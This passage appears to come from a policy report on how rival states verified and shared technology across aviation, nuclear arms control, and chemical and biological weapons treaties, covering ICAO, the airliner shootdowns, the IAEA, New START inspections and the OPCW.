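**Common standards.** A crew that lands abroad needs to understand the radio procedures, runway markings and charts. ICAO's members adopt shared standards for these and other matters, such as pilot licences and airworthiness. A country that departs from a standard must tell ICAO, so that others know where to be careful.

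The country where an airliner crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft can take part. Under ICAO's rules, the investigation's purpose is to prevent another accident, not to assign blame. A fault in one country's aircraft may kill another country's passengers, so both countries gain from publishing what investigators find.

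The convention confirms that each state controls the airspace above its territory. An airline therefore needs a rival state's permission to fly over it, and the rival's airline usually wants something in return.

These exchanges carry a low security risk in Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, because a report on a cracked wing or a misread altimeter does little to help an enemy choose targets.

The Soviet case is imperfect evidence of how much the need for routes mattered. Moscow pulled out of the Chicago conference before it opened and stayed outside ICAO for a quarter of a century. The Soviet airline Aeroflot and Pan American began flying between Moscow and New York in 1968, and the Soviet Union joined ICAO on 14 November 1970. By then Soviet relations with the West were also improving for other reasons, so ICAO membership may have been more a result of better relations than a cause.

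### Three airliners shot down

Armed forces have several times fired on aircraft that this system was supposed to protect. Three cases changed or tested the rules.

| Flight | Deaths | Who fired | What they apparently took it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean Air Lines 007, 1 September 1983 | 269 | A Soviet fighter | An American reconnaissance aircraft |
| Iran Air 655, 3 July 1988 | 290 | The US cruiser *Vincennes* | An Iranian F-14 fighter |
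| Malaysia Airlines MH17, 17 July 2014 | 298 | A missile crew in territory held by Russian-backed separatists in Ukraine | Probably a Ukrainian military aircraft |

The Korean airliner strayed over Soviet territory on its way from Anchorage to Seoul because its crew did not notice that the autopilot was holding a constant heading instead of following the planned route. An American reconnaissance aircraft had flown in the area earlier that night, and Soviet air defence assumed the intruder was another one. The fighter pilot, Gennadi Osipovich, said in a 1996 interview that he had recognized a civilian Boeing but that this had meant nothing to him, because a civilian aircraft is easy to convert to military use. The French delegation had made the same argument at Geneva in 1932.

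After the Soviet Union shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 in 1983, the United States accused it of knowingly killing civilians. The Soviet government first denied shooting the aircraft down, then insisted that it had been spying. Soviet searchers found the flight recorders but their government hid them, so ICAO could not complete its investigation until 1993, after Russia had handed them over. Rivals had been able to share accident reports, but this failed when an armed force had something to hide, even though the Soviet Union had belonged to ICAO for almost 13 years.

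In May 1984 ICAO's members unanimously adopted an amendment, Article 3 bis, which says that states must refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. It took effect only in 1998, when enough of them had ratified it. Practical measures came sooner. President Ronald Reagan promised to open GPS to civilian users, and in 1985 the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union agreed on direct communications between their air traffic controllers in the North Pacific. The agreement, a confidence-building measure between civilian agencies, addressed the danger of a lost airliner that nobody could identify.

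Iran Air 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airport that military aircraft also used, while the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Gulf. The airliner did not cross any forbidden border. Some of the ship's crew reported that it was descending towards them, but the ship's Aegis system, among the most advanced at sea, recorded it climbing and transmitting a civilian code. Most of the warnings went out on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive.

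The US Navy's inquiry blamed stress and the crew's expectation of an attack. The crew of the *Vincennes* therefore had the right information but misread it, an example of the misperception that Acton warned about.

Many Iranians believed the attack was deliberate, and some historians think it helped persuade Iran's leaders that the United States was entering the war on Iraq's side. Iran accepted a ceasefire with Iraq later that month. ICAO's investigators recommended better coordination between warships and civil air traffic control. In 1996 the United States settled Iran's case at the International Court of Justice and agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million, without admitting legal responsibility.

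MH17 was flying from Amsterdam to Kuala Lumpur at 33,000 feet when a missile hit it. Ukraine had closed the airspace over its eastern war zone only up to 32,000 feet, and about 160 airliners crossed the area that day. Dutch-led investigators traced the missile to a Russian army brigade. Russia denied involvement and blamed Ukraine. ICAO responded with new guidance on conflict zones and on sharing warnings about them, since a ban on firing at airliners does not protect them from a missile crew that does not realize it is firing at one.

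On 12 May 2025, ICAO's governing council upheld a complaint by Australia and the Netherlands that Russia had broken its obligations under Article 3 bis. The council had never before decided the merits of a dispute between member governments. Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice that September. The finding gave the families an official judgment, but it came 11 years after the attack, and the council cannot make an army change how it operates.

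Trust in technical safety generally survived these quarrels. Governments that accused each other of murder kept using the same radio procedures and recognizing each other's pilot licences, since giving them up would have endangered their own passengers. But this trust has limits too. In 2022, after Western sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine, Russia put hundreds of foreign-owned airliners on its own register while many were still on foreign ones, and ICAO issued a formal warning. The Chicago Convention forbids double registration because both countries may then claim responsibility for an aircraft's safety, or neither may accept it.

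### Open Skies

The Open Skies Treaty was meant to build trust between armed forces. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed mutual aerial photography in 1955, but Khrushchev dismissed it as spying. Members of NATO and the former Warsaw Pact signed the treaty in 1992, and it took effect in 2002. Each member could fly unarmed aircraft with cameras over any part of another member's territory at 72 hours' notice. Officers from the host country flew on board, and any member could buy copies of the pictures.

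The treaty limited camera resolution so that the flights could distinguish a tank from a truck but revealed much less than the best spy satellites. Large powers with their own satellites learned relatively little from the flights, but smaller countries gained evidence that did not depend on an ally's word. Members flew more than 1,500 missions before the United States left. Armed forces or defence ministries ran the flights in most countries, so military control of a technology does not rule out transparency if governments agree to provide it.

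In December 2018, after Russia seized three Ukrainian naval vessels near the Kerch Strait, the United States and several allies made a special flight over Ukraine to show support, using the treaty to send a political signal as well as to gather information. By then the United States was also complaining that Russia restricted flights near Georgia and over Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. Russia complained in turn about American restrictions.

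The United States withdrew from the Open Skies Treaty on 22 November 2020. Russia followed on 18 December 2021, less than ten weeks before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Despite the withdrawals, American officials and commercial satellite companies published evidence that winter of Russian troops massing, but many European governments still doubted that Russia would attack.

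## Nuclear weapons and nuclear power

Unlike aviation, which had civilian and military customers almost from the start, nuclear technology at first had only a military one. The US Army took over the atomic bomb project in 1942 and had spent about $2 billion on it by the end of the war. The project was so secret that Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. Universities did much of the research and companies such as DuPont built the plants, but the army paid them, controlled access to information, and used the first products. The Manhattan Project, which some people now propose as a model for AI, was military-led by all four tests of leadership.

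The secrecy kept the bomb hidden from Congress more effectively than from the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, passed the bomb's design to Soviet intelligence, and Joseph Stalin showed little surprise when Truman mentioned a new weapon at the Potsdam conference in July 1945. Stalin therefore knew about the bomb and that his wartime ally had tried to hide it.

In 1947 a civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over the American nuclear program from the army. It still mainly made bombs. The law that created it barred American officials from sharing nuclear secrets even with Britain, so formal civilian control changed very little about what a rival could see.

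### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, published a plan drafted largely by consultants under David Lilienthal, a public power administrator. The plan started from the premise that atomic weapons and useful atomic energy depend on the same industry and technology (quoted in Miller 2017, *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*). An inspector at a uranium enrichment plant could not tell from the machinery what its owner intended.

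The Acheson-Lilienthal report tried to solve this problem by proposing that an international authority own the uranium mines, the enrichment plants and the large reactors. Any nationally owned plant of this kind would then be a violation, so nobody would have to guess at its purpose. France had proposed much the same for large airliners in 1932, but airlines already existed then, whereas in 1946 there was no nuclear power industry to take over.

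Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations that June, added punishments that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed that governments first outlaw and destroy the bombs and then work out controls. At the end of December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

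Coe and Vaynman's trade-off applies especially strongly here. Foreign surveyors would have inspected Soviet mines and factories while only the United States had the bomb and American planners still had poor information about where to drop it. Stalin therefore had reason to refuse the offer even if he thought it was honest.

Support for international control of nuclear weapons may not have been entirely honest. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International control of powerful technology*, conclude from the years 1944 to 1951 that radical schemes can win broad support when a technology threatens human existence, but that this support can be "tenuous and cynical". They also think secrecy may have done harm. Zaidi (2021), in *A Battle for Atomic Internationalism*, finds that several schemes competed in the United States alone, and that their proponents' general ideas about world order shaped the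 schemes as much as fear of the bomb did.

The military origin of nuclear technology mattered most because of its effect on timing. By the time anyone discussed controls, the United States already had a weapon to give up and the Soviet Union was racing to build one.

### Atoms for Peace and the inspectors

By 1953 the Soviet Union and Britain had both tested bombs, so American secrecy protected little. On 8 December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that the nuclear governments give some of their uranium to an international agency, which would distribute it for use in electricity, farming and medicine. He thought the United States could spare more uranium than the Soviet Union could. The plan became known as Atoms for Peace.

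The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in Vienna in 1957. It was little used as a uranium bank because governments preferred to supply reactors and training directly to countries they chose. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, finds that governments chose recipients for strategic reasons and that concern about spreading nuclear weapons explains very little about their choices.

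The new civilian industry was partly military. Britain and France built power reactors that made both electricity and plutonium for bombs. The light-water reactor, now by far the most common type, came out of the US Navy's submarine programme. A senior American official complained in 1955 that many countries would soon produce large amounts of material equally useful for peace or war.

The IAEA's answer was safeguards, which resemble a financial audit. The host government declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check the declaration by weighing and sampling. For each plant and period they calculate

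material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

Measurements of nuclear material are never perfect, so the accounts rarely balance exactly. The IAEA judges losses against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for a first bomb, which it sets at 8 kilograms for plutonium. It aims to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within about a month, and allows longer for material that needs more processing before it could be used in a weapon.

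In a large plant, inspectors cannot rely on measurements alone to detect missing material. A plant that extracts 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year from spent fuel, with a measurement error of 1 per cent, could lose track of 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore also seal containers and put cameras in storage halls, so that nobody can move material between visits without leaving a trace.

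The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), signed from 1968, extended these checks to nearly the whole world. Five countries kept their nuclear weapons, and the other members promised not to acquire any and to accept safeguards. According to *At What Cost Perfection?*, the countries without nuclear weapons demanded moves towards disarmament, a test ban and help with nuclear power in return, and rejected "double discrimination", meaning limits on their peaceful technology as well as on weapons. The two superpowers drafted most of the treaty together. The Quincy Institute, an American think tank, says such cooperation spurred progress on nuclear security for decades.

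West Germany's reasoning in 1967 shows why a country might let its adversary's nationals inspect its reactors. Officials in Bonn worried that the Soviet Union would send inspectors to steal industrial secrets, but they did not mention any danger to the rest of the country's defences. They also thought Moscow would be less tempted to attack if it could confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb. This fits what Vaynman and Volpe expect of a technology whose civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart but whose range of uses is narrow.

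This evidence concerns countries without nuclear weapons. The NPT does not require the five recognized nuclear-weapon states to admit IAEA inspectors anywhere, although all five later opened some civilian sites voluntarily.

Safeguards also work best where a government has declared its plants. Iraq joined the NPT and then, after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, acquired enrichment technology largely in secret. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme there and judged that Iraq would need a foreign reactor, preferably a power reactor. According to Miller, Iraq was probably only a few years from a crude weapon when the 1991 Gulf War interrupted its work.

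### Does nuclear power spread the bomb?

Atoms for Peace was a mistake if civilian nuclear help makes it easier to build weapons. Political scientists have used data to test whether it does and have reached opposite conclusions.

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, assembled more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to finish one, especially if they also faced a security threat. This held even for help that looks harmless, such as training scientists.

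Four critics replied in Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010), *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. One of them, Matthew Kroenig, had previously linked the spread of nuclear weapons to a much narrower kind of help: technology for enrichment or reprocessing (extracting plutonium from spent fuel) and bomb designs.

Miller asked instead whether countries that actually build power reactors go on to seek the bomb. His main data record, for each country in each year from 1954 to 2000, whether it had a power reactor and whether it began pursuing weapons the following year. He then compared weapons programmes with and without an accompanying energy programme, looking at how they fared and how well American intelligence understood them.

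| Measure | With energy programme | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of starting to pursue weapons (reactor operating or under construction) | 0.51% | 0.20% |
| Same, counting only operating reactors | 0.17% | 0.25% |
| Weapons programmes that produced a bomb, since 1954 | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| US assessments that underestimated the weapons programme | 14.8% | 51.5% |
| US assessments that overestimated it | 48.1% | 15.2% |
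| Years of weapons pursuit spent under US sanctions | 29% | 8.9% |

Countries with reactors are also richer and more industrial, which could explain the apparent link between nuclear power and weapons in the first row. When Miller controls for wealth and industry, an energy programme raises the odds of seeking weapons by about 40 per cent, but this effect is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Having an industrial base multiplies the odds by seven. The effect of nuclear energy is negative in seven of his nine main models and statistically significant in none.

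The order of events also counts against the view that nuclear power programmes lead to weapons programmes. Only five countries (Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan) began an energy programme before they pursued weapons, and only Argentina had a power reactor running by then. Scholars dispute whether Argentina wanted a bomb. Another 28 countries built or inherited power reactors and never pursued weapons.

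These percentages rest on few cases, however. The 0.51 per cent in the first row represents about four decisions to seek the bomb, and the 0.20 per cent about eleven. Miller concedes that his tests have limited power to detect an effect. The comparison of success rates is also sensitive to how a single country is classified. If North Korea, where an international consortium briefly worked on power reactors, is moved to the other column, the success rates become 50 per cent with an energy programme and 28.5 per cent without.

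Fuhrmann and Miller may both be right, because they measured different things. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed nuclear power agreements but never started building a reactor. Miller leaves out research reactors, arguing that the policy debate is about power stations.

Miller's main measure would not have included the reactor that mattered most to India's bomb. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device in the Rajasthan desert, using plutonium from a research reactor supplied by Canada that used American heavy water. India had promised to use the reactor for peaceful purposes and called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". Miller does count India as a country that got the bomb with an energy programme, and agrees that it used the programme to justify plants that made bomb material.

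After the Indian test, suppliers tightened their rules and formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1978 the United States made its exports conditional on safeguards at every nuclear plant in the buyer's country, including those it had not supplied. Miller thinks this dependence on imports is one reason energy programmes restrain governments. Taiwanese officials discussing American pressure in 1977 mostly favoured giving way, because they expected half the island's electricity to come from nuclear plants and the United States controlled the fuel. Sweden had planned its energy programme partly as a route to a bomb, but by the 1960s the cheapest reactors needed American uranium, which came with American inspections. But both governments were friendly to Washington, and Taiwan also feared losing American protection.

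The rows on intelligence bear most directly on transparency. When a country had a nuclear energy programme, American analysts could track its imports and photograph its buildings, so they seldom missed an accompanying weapons effort. But they more often overestimated such efforts, so their assessments were only slightly more accurate overall, correct about 37 per cent of the time against 33 per cent for countries without an energy programme. The sample contains only declassified assessments, which may leave out embarrassing failures.

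Overestimating a programme can be dangerous too. Attackers have repeatedly struck nuclear sites, and the introduction to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* notes that many of the targeted programmes were "peaceful" and under IAEA safeguards. Osirak was one of them. Statistical work published by the Rising Powers Initiative finds that a state's risk of attack rises as it gets closer to a bomb and falls sharply once it has one. On that evidence, a state is most at risk as it nears a bomb, when civilian and military programmes look most alike.

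### Crisis tools that came after the danger

The superpowers had been able to destroy each other's cities for years before they had a quick way to exchange messages. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed about twelve hours to receive and decode Khrushchev's first long offer of a settlement. When he decided to withdraw the missiles, he had his decision announced on Moscow radio because the diplomatic channels were too slow.

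Neither leader had full control of his forces. On 27 October a Soviet crew in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without permission from Moscow, and another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace near Alaska. The same day American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Washington had told Moscow that it would use such charges as a signal to surface, but the submarine's captain apparently never received the message. By some accounts he considered firing the torpedo, and a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it.

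The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963 and had it working by the end of August. It was a teleprinter link, not a telephone, because written messages gave leaders time to think and reduced mistakes in translation. The American terminal was in the Pentagon. In June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to explain that American aircraft heading towards the fighting were going to help the *Liberty*, an American ship under attack. Without the message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was joining the war.

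American and Soviet warships still shadowed each other closely, aimed guns at each other and sometimes collided, as they did twice in two days in the Sea of Japan in May 1967. The Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972 required captains to stay clear of the other side's formations, use agreed signals, and stop simulating attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. Naval officers did much of the negotiating, and the two navies met every year to review complaints.

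The agreement worked because captains on both sides wanted to avoid a collision, much as airlines and accident investigators on both sides wanted to avoid a crash. It did not limit the size of either fleet or reveal where its submarines were. Armed forces can evidently build this practical trust as well as civilian agencies can, but these two navies did so only after about 25 years of the Cold War, and they left some disputes unresolved. In February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because the governments disagreed about the right of passage through Soviet waters.

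### Three inspections or seven

A ban on all nuclear tests would have slowed the development of new weapons. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union seemed close to agreeing on one. Their most visible disagreement was over the number of on-site inspections allowed each year. Khrushchev offered three and Washington wanted seven (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*).

Inspections mattered because instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. A site visit could settle a doubtful case, but it could also give spies a look at the area. The United States had earlier asked for as many as twenty visits. Khrushchev apparently believed American negotiators had hinted that three would be enough, and felt they had tricked him.

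Daley calls both numbers, seven inspections and three, political judgements about how much uncertainty a government would accept. No seismologist had worked out that seven would detect cheating and three would not. In the terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, the governments were arguing about how large τ, the chance of detection, had to be.

Technical facts limited the argument over a test ban. A country could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a very large underground cavity, a method known as decoupling. Opponents of a ban assumed that a cheat could easily find or dig such a cavity and hide the work. Supporters pointed to the difficulty of doing so and the consequences of being caught. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, says that both sides made real technical claims, but that neither side's preferred standard followed from the science.

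In August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which each country could detect for itself. The treaty allowed underground tests. An international group of scientists later spent two decades developing and trying out a monitoring system for a complete ban. Governments signed a treaty banning all tests in 1996, but it has never entered into force.

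### Counting warheads

Early limits on strategic missiles, from 1972, relied on satellites for verification. Satellites became adequate partly because missiles had become easier to distinguish from space launchers. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 introduced inspectors, and the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under it by 1991. Resident inspectors were stationed at plants in Votkinsk, Russia, and Magna, Utah. The treaty limited inspections to 13 years because officials on both sides feared what inspectors might learn by living near a military site for a long time.

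The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991, extended inspections to long-range missiles and bombers. Its successor, New START, took effect in 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each bomber counted as one warhead, regardless of how many it carried.

A New START inspection of a missile base shows how the negotiators protected secrets while allowing a check:

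1. The host gave the inspectors the number of warheads on each deployed missile at the base.
2. The inspectors picked one missile.
3. The host's crew opened its nose out of sight and put covers over the warheads.
4. The inspectors counted the covered objects and compared the total with the declared number.
5. If the host said that an object was not nuclear, they could check it with a radiation detector.

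The inspectors learned how many warheads the missile carried and almost nothing about their design. The host did not know in advance which missile they would choose, so a false declaration risked being exposed. Each side could conduct up to 18 inspections a year, and both exchanged data on their forces twice a year.

Military control probably made this arrangement easier. Governments owned every missile, the bases had no civilian customers, and no company had a commercial process to hide. But transparency depended on political relations. Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the Covid pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its part in the treaty in February 2023, during its war against Ukraine, but said it would keep to the numerical limits. For the treaty's last three years, each side again relied mostly on its own intelligence.

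### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026, and no treaty now limits American and Russian strategic weapons. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that President Trump turned down Vladimir Putin's offer to keep observing the treaty's central limits while the two sides negotiated. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a "new era" of arms control that would include China.

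Accounts differ on whether an informal arrangement replaced the treaty. Two days after the treaty lapsed, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the governments talked. Those six months ended in August with no sign of talks. The Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), quoted a source saying there was no dialogue at all and Moscow saw no point in offering new initiatives. DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, reports that the Kremlin's spokesman said in late September that negotiations should have begun "yesterday" and would take a long time.

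Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping discussed nuclear weapons for part of an 80-minute meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation. The Arms Control Association calls this useful but "woefully insufficient", and points out that the three countries, with Britain and France, have held a formal dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament. By December the three countries were not negotiating limits. The expiry of New START did not end the hotline or the Incidents at Sea agreement, which never depended on the treaty.

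### Parity, fear and luck

Armed forces led nuclear weapons technology throughout the Cold War. The Berlin and Cuban crises took place in the 1950s and early 1960s, when there were no limits on weapons, and the first treaties on strategic arms followed in the 1970s. Military leadership cannot explain this change because it was present in both periods. It may have made agreements easier to carry out, since a few governments owned all the relevant technology, but those governments wanted agreements for other reasons.

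Parity is the strongest candidate explanation. The United States was far ahead in long-range weapons in 1962, but the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in long-range missiles by the end of the decade. Talks on limiting these missiles opened in November 1969. Once neither side could expect to win a nuclear war by striking first, each had less to lose from letting the other count its missiles. China fits this explanation well. Its nuclear forces were just as military as theirs, but it had far fewer weapons and for decades gave that as its reason for staying out of the talks.

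The timing of the hotline and the partial test ban supports the view that fear led to arms control. Both came within ten months of the Cuban missile crisis, which had shown Kennedy and Khrushchev how little they controlled, and before the Soviet Union reached nuclear parity with the United States. But fear seems to have produced modest measures quickly and to have contributed less to the larger treaties, which needed years of negotiation and a Soviet leadership that no longer felt inferior.

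Luck is hard to rule out as part of the reason the superpowers avoided nuclear war, though its role can't be measured. On 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after the Soviet Union shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, the Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, decided that it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more. The superpowers had by then had a hotline for twenty years and rough nuclear parity for more than ten, but these didn't help him determine whether the signal was real.

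## Chemicals and biotechnology

Chemical and biotechnology companies both make things that a weapons programme could use, and governments have banned both chemical and biological weapons. Only the chemical ban has inspectors. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspected 200 industrial sites in 39 countries in 2025, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Both industries are far larger and more varied than nuclear power, so size alone cannot explain why only one ban has inspectors.

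### A ban without inspectors

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons but let governments make and keep them. When President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, Britain was already proposing a separate treaty on biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which bans developing, making and stockpiling these weapons, opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975.

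The Biological Weapons Convention has no routine on-site verification, which Lentzos (2015), in *3D BIO*, calls unusual for an arms control treaty. The negotiators left it out because the Soviet Union would not have accepted inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe add that Washington saw little military value in biological weapons and assumed that Moscow would have few incentives to cheat, but the Soviet leadership did not share this view.

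Whether an activity violates the treaty also depends on its purpose. A laboratory may keep dangerous organisms for medicine or defence, but not for weapons, and the treaty sets no list or quantity to separate permitted from banned work. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

### Biopreparat

The Soviet government set up Biopreparat in 1973, a year after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. Officially it was a civilian organization that developed vaccines and other medicines, and it did produce some. Its main purpose was to develop biological weapons for the Ministry of Defence, which also had its own laboratories. Biopreparat grew into a network of institutes and factories with tens of thousands of employees. It was military-led, judging by who paid for it, who controlled it and how secret it was.

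The cover worked because weapons research and medical research use much of the same equipment and expertise. Even after anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, in April 1979 and killed at least 66 people, the United States suspected a weapons programme but could not prove it. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and some respected Western scientists found this plausible.

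Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, gave the West its first detailed account of the Soviet biological weapons programme after he defected to Britain in October 1989. He was on a business trip to Paris at the time, which the programme's civilian cover had given him a reason to make.

Britain and the United States raised the matter privately with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites, where their hosts denied everything. That December a Soviet team visited American sites, including former weapons facilities. The team included Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, who emigrated to the United States in 1992. Alibek later wrote that he had believed the Americans still had a secret programme until the trip changed his mind. Before the inspections, Soviet officials could assume that the other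 side was cheating too.

### The trilateral visits

President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet programme had existed. That September, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to let each other visit any non-military biological site at any time, while protecting commercial secrets. Visits to military sites were to follow.

British and American officials visited four Russian sites in October 1993 and January 1994, according to a minister's answer in the UK parliamentary record. Russian officials then visited three American sites and one British site in February and March 1994. The minister refused to name any of the sites, citing rules on commercial confidences. Officials met twice more that year and discussed "rules of the road" for visiting military laboratories, but those visits never took place.

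The encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention* quotes David Kelly, a British inspector who took part, as saying the agreement "failed dramatically". Russia had not fully accounted for the Soviet programme or the activities it had inherited and continued. The visits opened part of Biopreparat to foreigners, which would have been unthinkable a few years earlier. But the agreement left access to military laboratories for later negotiation, which allowed the Russian army to keep its sites closed.

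### Why chemical companies accepted inspectors

Talks on a complete ban on chemical weapons began in 1980. Western governments insisted on compulsory inspections, and the Soviet Union accepted them in 1987. The negotiators then had to decide how to check thousands of ordinary chemical plants. Governments worried that inspectors would see unrelated military secrets, and companies worried about their trade secrets.

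Vaynman and Volpe find that the companies' worries were manageable. Safety and environmental officials already inspected chemical plants in many countries, so companies were used to admitting inspectors and keeping records. The technology was also mature, and a competitor would learn little from a visit. Industry representatives helped the negotiators write the procedures, and several governments tested them at working plants.

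Chemical companies had their own reasons to support the Chemical Weapons Convention. They did not want the public to associate them with poison gas, and the treaty would restrict trade in some chemicals with countries that did not join. By 1997 the main American chemical trade association was lobbying the Senate to ratify it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in 1997. It protects trade secrets in two main ways. First, it sorts chemicals into three lists by how much peaceful use they have, and inspectors look hardest at plants handling chemicals with the least, so a company knows roughly what inspectors will want to see. Second, under "managed access", a host can lock papers in a safe or cover a sensitive machine, much as Russian and American crews covered their warheads during New START inspections.

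### Inspection on demand

Routine inspections cover sites that a government has declared. For any other site, a member can request a challenge inspection, which works as follows:

1. The accusing government tells the OPCW which site it suspects and why.
2. The OPCW's Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, but only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so.
3. The accused government gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country. It cannot refuse them.
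4. The two sides negotiate what the inspectors may see. The host must let them into the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country.
5. The inspectors have up to 84 hours there. If the host keeps something covered, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is not breaking the treaty.

The United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" in 1984, but later became reluctant to open its own secret sites. Britain held practice inspections at its military bases and concluded that managed access could protect sensitive information.

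No government requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. A government that requests one looks foolish if inspectors find nothing, and it may face a request in return. Inspections also take several days to begin, which gives a government that is cheating time to remove evidence. The procedure may still deter some governments from cheating, but this is hard to judge because no one has used it.

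### What the inspectors have verified

On 7 July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its chemical weapons, which were also the last of the world's declared stockpiles. Eight countries had declared a total of 72,304 tonnes, according to NACWC, India's national authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States finished 11 years after the treaty's final deadline. Russia, which had the largest stockpile, finished in 2017. Members of the treaty also declared 97 factories that had made chemical weapons, of which they destroyed 74 and converted 23 to peaceful uses.

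By September 2019, there had been 3,259 inspections of chemical weapons sites, according to a United Nations paper. Industry inspections, which are counted separately, passed 3,000 in 2015, according to the OPCW. Of the 200 industry inspections in 2025, 130 were at general chemical plants outside the three lists. The OPCW plans 210 for 2026 but has warned that rising costs and worsening security may prevent it from completing them.

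Inspectors have also helped China and Japan, two rivals, deal with a grievance from the Second World War. Japan left chemical weapons in China at the end of the war and is now paying to remove them. By the end of January 2026, it had destroyed 149,378 of 174,417 declared items, with OPCW inspectors checking the work. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside the Chemical Weapons Convention.

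However, a declared stockpile includes only what a government admits to having. In March 2018, less than six months after the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared weapons, a nerve agent poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. In February 2026, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden said that a toxin had killed the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Factory inspections are unlikely to detect the small amounts needed for an assassination, and they have not made these governments trust Russia.

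### Syria

In August 2013 a nerve gas attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, and the United States threatened to bomb Syria. Russia, Syria's ally, helped to arrange a deal under which Syria would join the Chemical Weapons Convention and give up its chemical weapons. The treaty gave Washington and Moscow a way out of a dangerous confrontation. International teams removed about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals within a year.

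But President Bashar al-Assad's government did not declare everything, and its forces continued to use chemical weapons. In January 2026 OPCW investigators reported reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian military helicopter had dropped a chemical cylinder on Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 people. In 2017 Russia used its Security Council veto to end an earlier joint UN-OPCW investigation. OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, but no government asked for a challenge inspection.

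The inspectors gained much better access after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. By March 2026 they had visited 20 of more than 100 sites that may have belonged to the programme. The new authorities had also given them over 50,000 pages of documents. Nineteen of the 26 gaps and inconsistencies that the OPCW had found in Syria's declarations since 2014 were still unresolved.

Even a cooperative government can lose track of weapons. In January 2026 inspectors went to a base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders, which they had asked the authorities to keep in place. Someone had removed them a month earlier, and officials said a local scrapyard had destroyed them.

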